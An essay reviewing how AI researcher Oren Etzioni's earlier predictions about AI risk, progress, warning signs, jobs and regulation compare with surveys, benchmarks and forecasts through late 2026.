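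Researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to future AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", based on 1,321 answers to one question, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but Grace and colleagues found that 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

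Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans. The extinction question did not require this assumption, although mentioning extinction may itself suggest the idea to respondents.

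AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods defends the survey by noting that the group pays respondents, tests questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and asks about the same topic in several ways. AI Impacts also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. These are sensible precautions, but they can't capture the opinions of people who, like Dietterich, declined to take part because they disliked the questions.

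*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that took nearly the opposite approach. In June and July 2024, a University College London team contacted 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey; 5.3% finished it. Respondents wrote their own answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", a question that did not suggest extinction. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% judged the benefits greater or the two balanced.

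These figures support Etzioni better than his own do, because few researchers named extinction when they could choose any subject. But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may well worry most about fake news, which is already here. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also splits related fears into separate categories, listing alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) apart from existential risk (3.4%). Together they come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories.

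O'Donovan and colleagues also summarize two other surveys. One covered 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The other covered 2,352 AI scientists, and the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

Researchers may also be less expert on this subject than their titles suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Etzioni's Fellows certainly knew how AI worked in 2016, but they may not have thought much about how it might go wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about every number here, including the alarming ones.

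Researchers' opinions may have changed since the London survey. Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That doesn't mean they expected extinction, but their view differs sharply from Etzioni's, who warned against constraints.

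Four months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately, and described "a real risk" that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatures can't show what share of the signatories' colleagues agreed, because only people who agree with a petition sign it. Still, the signatories build these systems, and Etzioni's 2016 article had appealed to "the people who should really know".

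## Have his predictions held up?

In 2014 Etzioni gave a fourth-grade science test as an example of what AI could not do. His own institute, AI2, launched Project Aristo that year to build a program that could reliably answer grade-school science questions, and over the next five years its work made his example out of date. Etzioni later made other predictions about when powerful AI would arrive, what would warn people of it, and what AI would do for them in the meantime.

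### School science tests

AI2 chose school exams because they seem to require reasoning, language and common sense. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014), a position paper published a month before the essay, questioned whether they were a good measure. Examiners don't ask children about things every child knows, so a program could do well on the exam and still lack that common sense.

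AI2's own program failed an eighth-grade science exam from New York State, so the institute turned the exam into a public contest with a $50,000 prize. No team scored above 60%, as Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reported, and Etzioni pointed out that this was only the multiple-choice part. (Carmichael put the number of teams at 8,000. That is probably a slip, because Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, count 780, and Etzioni was one of the colleagues.)

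*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports that by 2019 Aristo was scoring more than 90% on eighth-grade questions, up from 59.3% for the best system of 2016, and more than 83% on twelfth-grade questions. The questions were new to Aristo, but AI2 left out those that used diagrams or needed a written answer. Language models, which are programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, contributed a lot to the improvement.

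Etzioni had not expected AI to gain general ability so soon. In May 2018, Pasovsky asked him in *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star* where AI would be in ten years. He expected systems to remain narrow, doing tasks such as playing Go or recognizing faces. He said one might beat the world's best Minecraft player, but it "still won't notice that the room is on fire".

That forecast has about 18 months left, but it has already failed on its main point. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers first looked wrong only because the human solutions contained errors. The same model also writes software, so it is hardly narrow in Etzioni's sense.

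Etzioni's burning-room example has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) is a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a question counted only if a model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, their average fell to 86%. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, Etzioni's point that machines fail at some tasks people find easy remains true eight years later, though for far fewer tasks.

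Etzioni had noticed the same unevenness. He told GeekWire in early 2026 that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability" and that an agent may save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

### The 25-year horizon

In 2016, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away, meaning after 2041, as beyond the foreseeable horizon. In 2020 he still thought AI was decades away from the versatility of a five-year-old.

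His reasons were partly historical. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview about OpenAI's new language model, he recalled that the first theorem-proving program had made human-level intelligence seem close in the 1950s, and that expert systems had later raised similar hopes. He called GPT-3 "déjà vu all over again". It only computed which word was likely to come next, and he did not think it understood a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. But he allowed that it might be another route to intelligence, since a Boeing 747 flies without resembling a bird.

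Earlier AI breakthroughs had stalled, which was a good reason to doubt any particular new one, but not proof that language models would stall too. Etzioni said nobody should rely on GPT-3 to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, but six years later its successors were doing research calculations in physics.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development considerably. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

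Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published that month ("AI researchers debate what we should do next"). Full automation is not quite the same as superintelligence, but if the two arrived at the same time, Erdil's median would make it slightly more likely than not that Etzioni's horizon was too distant. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

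None of this proves Etzioni wrong about the date; only the arrival of such AI before 2041 could do that. The AI Futures forecasters changed their minds quickly. Before the update, even the one who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that change this fast deserve some suspicion, but they are also a reason not to rely on a fixed cut-off. Anyone who set the problem aside in 2016 because it lay beyond 2041 would have had no reason to start preparing, and might now have a year left to do so.

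### Four warning signs

In 2020, Etzioni gave himself a better test by publishing a list of "canaries", developments that would warn people that human-level AI was getting close. He told Stanford HAI that he was tired of "speculative back and forth". He left out victories at games because, he argued, people had framed the problem and designed the solution. That October he said that none of the developments on his list had happened.

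Of these, the limited Turing test is the one that machines have most clearly passed since. The full test requires a computer to pass for a human in conversation, and Etzioni thought that a machine able to do this would already have human-level intelligence. A limited version would show only that a program understood ordinary language. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa could not answer because it could not tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag.

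The computer scientist Hector Levesque had designed a contest around such sentences. The best program in 2016 scored 58%, and the prize required 90%, according to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022). By the time Etzioni wrote his list, progress was already quick. A reader commenting on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical reply on LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 had raised the best language-model score from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another reader thought the format so narrow that programs could learn to beat it without understanding much. That objection is no longer a reason to think the warning sign has yet to appear, because Etzioni also asked for "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", and people now have those with chatbots every day.

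Etzioni's standard for self-driving cars was human-level driving, and Waymo's driverless cars seem to have met it on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The company found that over more than 270 million miles they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans" (November 2026). But Etzioni had also worried about unusual situations, and on 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt.

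For Etzioni, an AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues across a wide range of cases. Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, tested the first of these skills. Google's AMIE system and a group of primary-care doctors interviewed actors playing patients, using text chat, and specialists rated AMIE higher on most measures. The result is impressive, but a text chat with an actor leaves out the physical examination and most of what happens afterwards, so AMIE meets only part of Etzioni's standard.

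Etzioni's favourite canary, or warning sign, was AI that formulates its own learning problems. He compared machine learning to baby penguins being fed by their parents: people decide what the program should learn, prepare the data and define success, and the program does only the "last mile". Models now do much more of that work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?". None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Those are weaknesses in framing a problem, so this warning sign has probably appeared only in part.

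### Would there be ample time?

Etzioni wrote that once a canary on the list fell, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

*Response to Oren Etzioni* argued that this was inconsistent. Etzioni had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", which would leave ample time only if preparing for it were quick. The reply, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compared him to someone who would fund disease control only after a local epidemic had begun. A commenter added that researchers need some answers much earlier, such as which approach to AI is most likely to produce a system people can use safely.

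Etzioni also thought that preparing for a very unlikely catastrophe was a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. Such arguments can justify almost anything. According to the reply, people buckle their seat belts and insure their houses against risks smaller than that of human-level AI arriving soon. This is the better argument, provided the risk isn't tiny, and one of the forecasters who expect slower progress puts the chance of human-level AI before 2029 at 20%.

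If ChatGPT passed the limited Turing test when it was released at the end of 2022, Etzioni's canaries gave about five years' warning on the AI Futures Project's forecast and about 17 on Erdil's median. Seventeen years might be ample, but about four have already passed. In his August 2026 GeekWire column, Etzioni could report only that the off switch he demanded in 2017 had become "a product category". One of his examples, the Seattle start-up Certiv, had launched in March with $4.2 million.

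Neither side mentioned that the warning signs are also hard to judge in practice. Three of the four have only partly appeared, so people who disagree about AI can disagree about each of them. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for identifying early warning signs and tied it to how societies govern AI. Etzioni said what to watch for, but not who should act or what they should do before all the signs have appeared.

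### Has AI empowered people?

Etzioni's optimism about road safety looks justified. In 2018 he told Pasovsky that AI could cut road deaths and injuries in America by an estimated 80%. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is close to that, though it covers only one company's cars on the roads it has chosen. In 2016 he predicted that driving would be a hobby within 25 years, which means by 2041.

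The evidence about work is more mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But developers under such orders can raise this number partly by splitting their work into smaller changes, and when the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the number of reversals doubles too.

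The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect on coding with its effect on the software that reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. So AI had made the programmers much faster at the part of the job it could do, and the rest of the job had become the bottleneck.

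Company profits show a similar gap. In McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026", 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is a poor measure of empowerment, since a company can pass its gains on to customers or workers. But the three results together suggest that AI has so far increased the number of tasks people do more than the number of things they finish that others want.

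In the extracts that UW CSE posted, Etzioni also didn't discuss people whom AI might replace. He mentioned the fear of becoming irrelevant only as a source of confusion. By 2020 he was calling worry about jobs "very legitimate", and he went further in August 2026, after Bill Gates published an essay predicting mass unemployment and economic turmoil. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni (2026) agreed that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the taxes that pay for the safety net.

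*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2025) used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment had fallen by 13% relative to that of less exposed workers, while older people in the same occupations had mostly kept their jobs. Etzioni's list of warning signs did not include a fall in young workers' employment. The finding also makes the weavers in his 2014 essay look less foolish, since they feared that looms would take their livelihoods.

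### From off switches to robot taxes

Etzioni's list of selected works at the University of Washington shows how early he came to support regulation. He published "How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence" in 2017 and "Should AI Technology be Regulated? Yes, and Here's How" in 2018, when he also proposed a Hippocratic oath for people who build AI. In 2019 he called for automatic audits of high-stakes AI decisions and argued that the basis for an international AI treaty already existed.

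In 2018, Etzioni wanted regulators to oversee the AI applications that can save or take lives, such as cars and weapons. He opposed laws that would force AI systems to explain their decisions, because he expected companies to comply only superficially, and because judges and politicians can't reliably explain their own decisions either. He told Stanford HAI that a driver who misuses a partly automated car's system should be at fault, and that the manufacturer should be at fault if the system doesn't work as specified.

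Etzioni still held many of these views in 2026. He still calls AI a tool and wants an off switch, although he now emphasizes limits enforced by software outside the model. He also still worries that rivals will overtake a country that slows down, and partly for this reason he objected to Gates's proposed tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, he asked Hutchinson (2026) whether people wouldn't simply use Chinese models if America taxed its own tokens.

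He also said that taxing tokens was like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter, because tokens measure effort rather than the displacement of workers. The programming studies support him, since they found far more activity than finished software. He supported a tax on robots that replace workers. But if the young people losing out are mostly in office jobs, software is replacing them, and a tax on robots wouldn't cover it.

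His sense of urgency has changed more than his policies. In 2016 he thought superintelligence was too distant to foresee. Asked in August 2026 about the problems Gates had described, he told Hutchinson that it was not too late to act but "may well be too late three years from now". He was talking about jobs and misuse rather than extinction, so he was not reversing his earlier view, but he no longer saw ample time to act.

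Etzioni wants better policies from existing U.S. government agencies, not new agencies. Since he also distrusts corporate self-regulation, an existing agency would have to check that the boundaries a developer sets for its AI agents work. This is a different job from inspecting cars, and the agency would have to hire people who can find weaknesses in those boundaries before the AI agents do.
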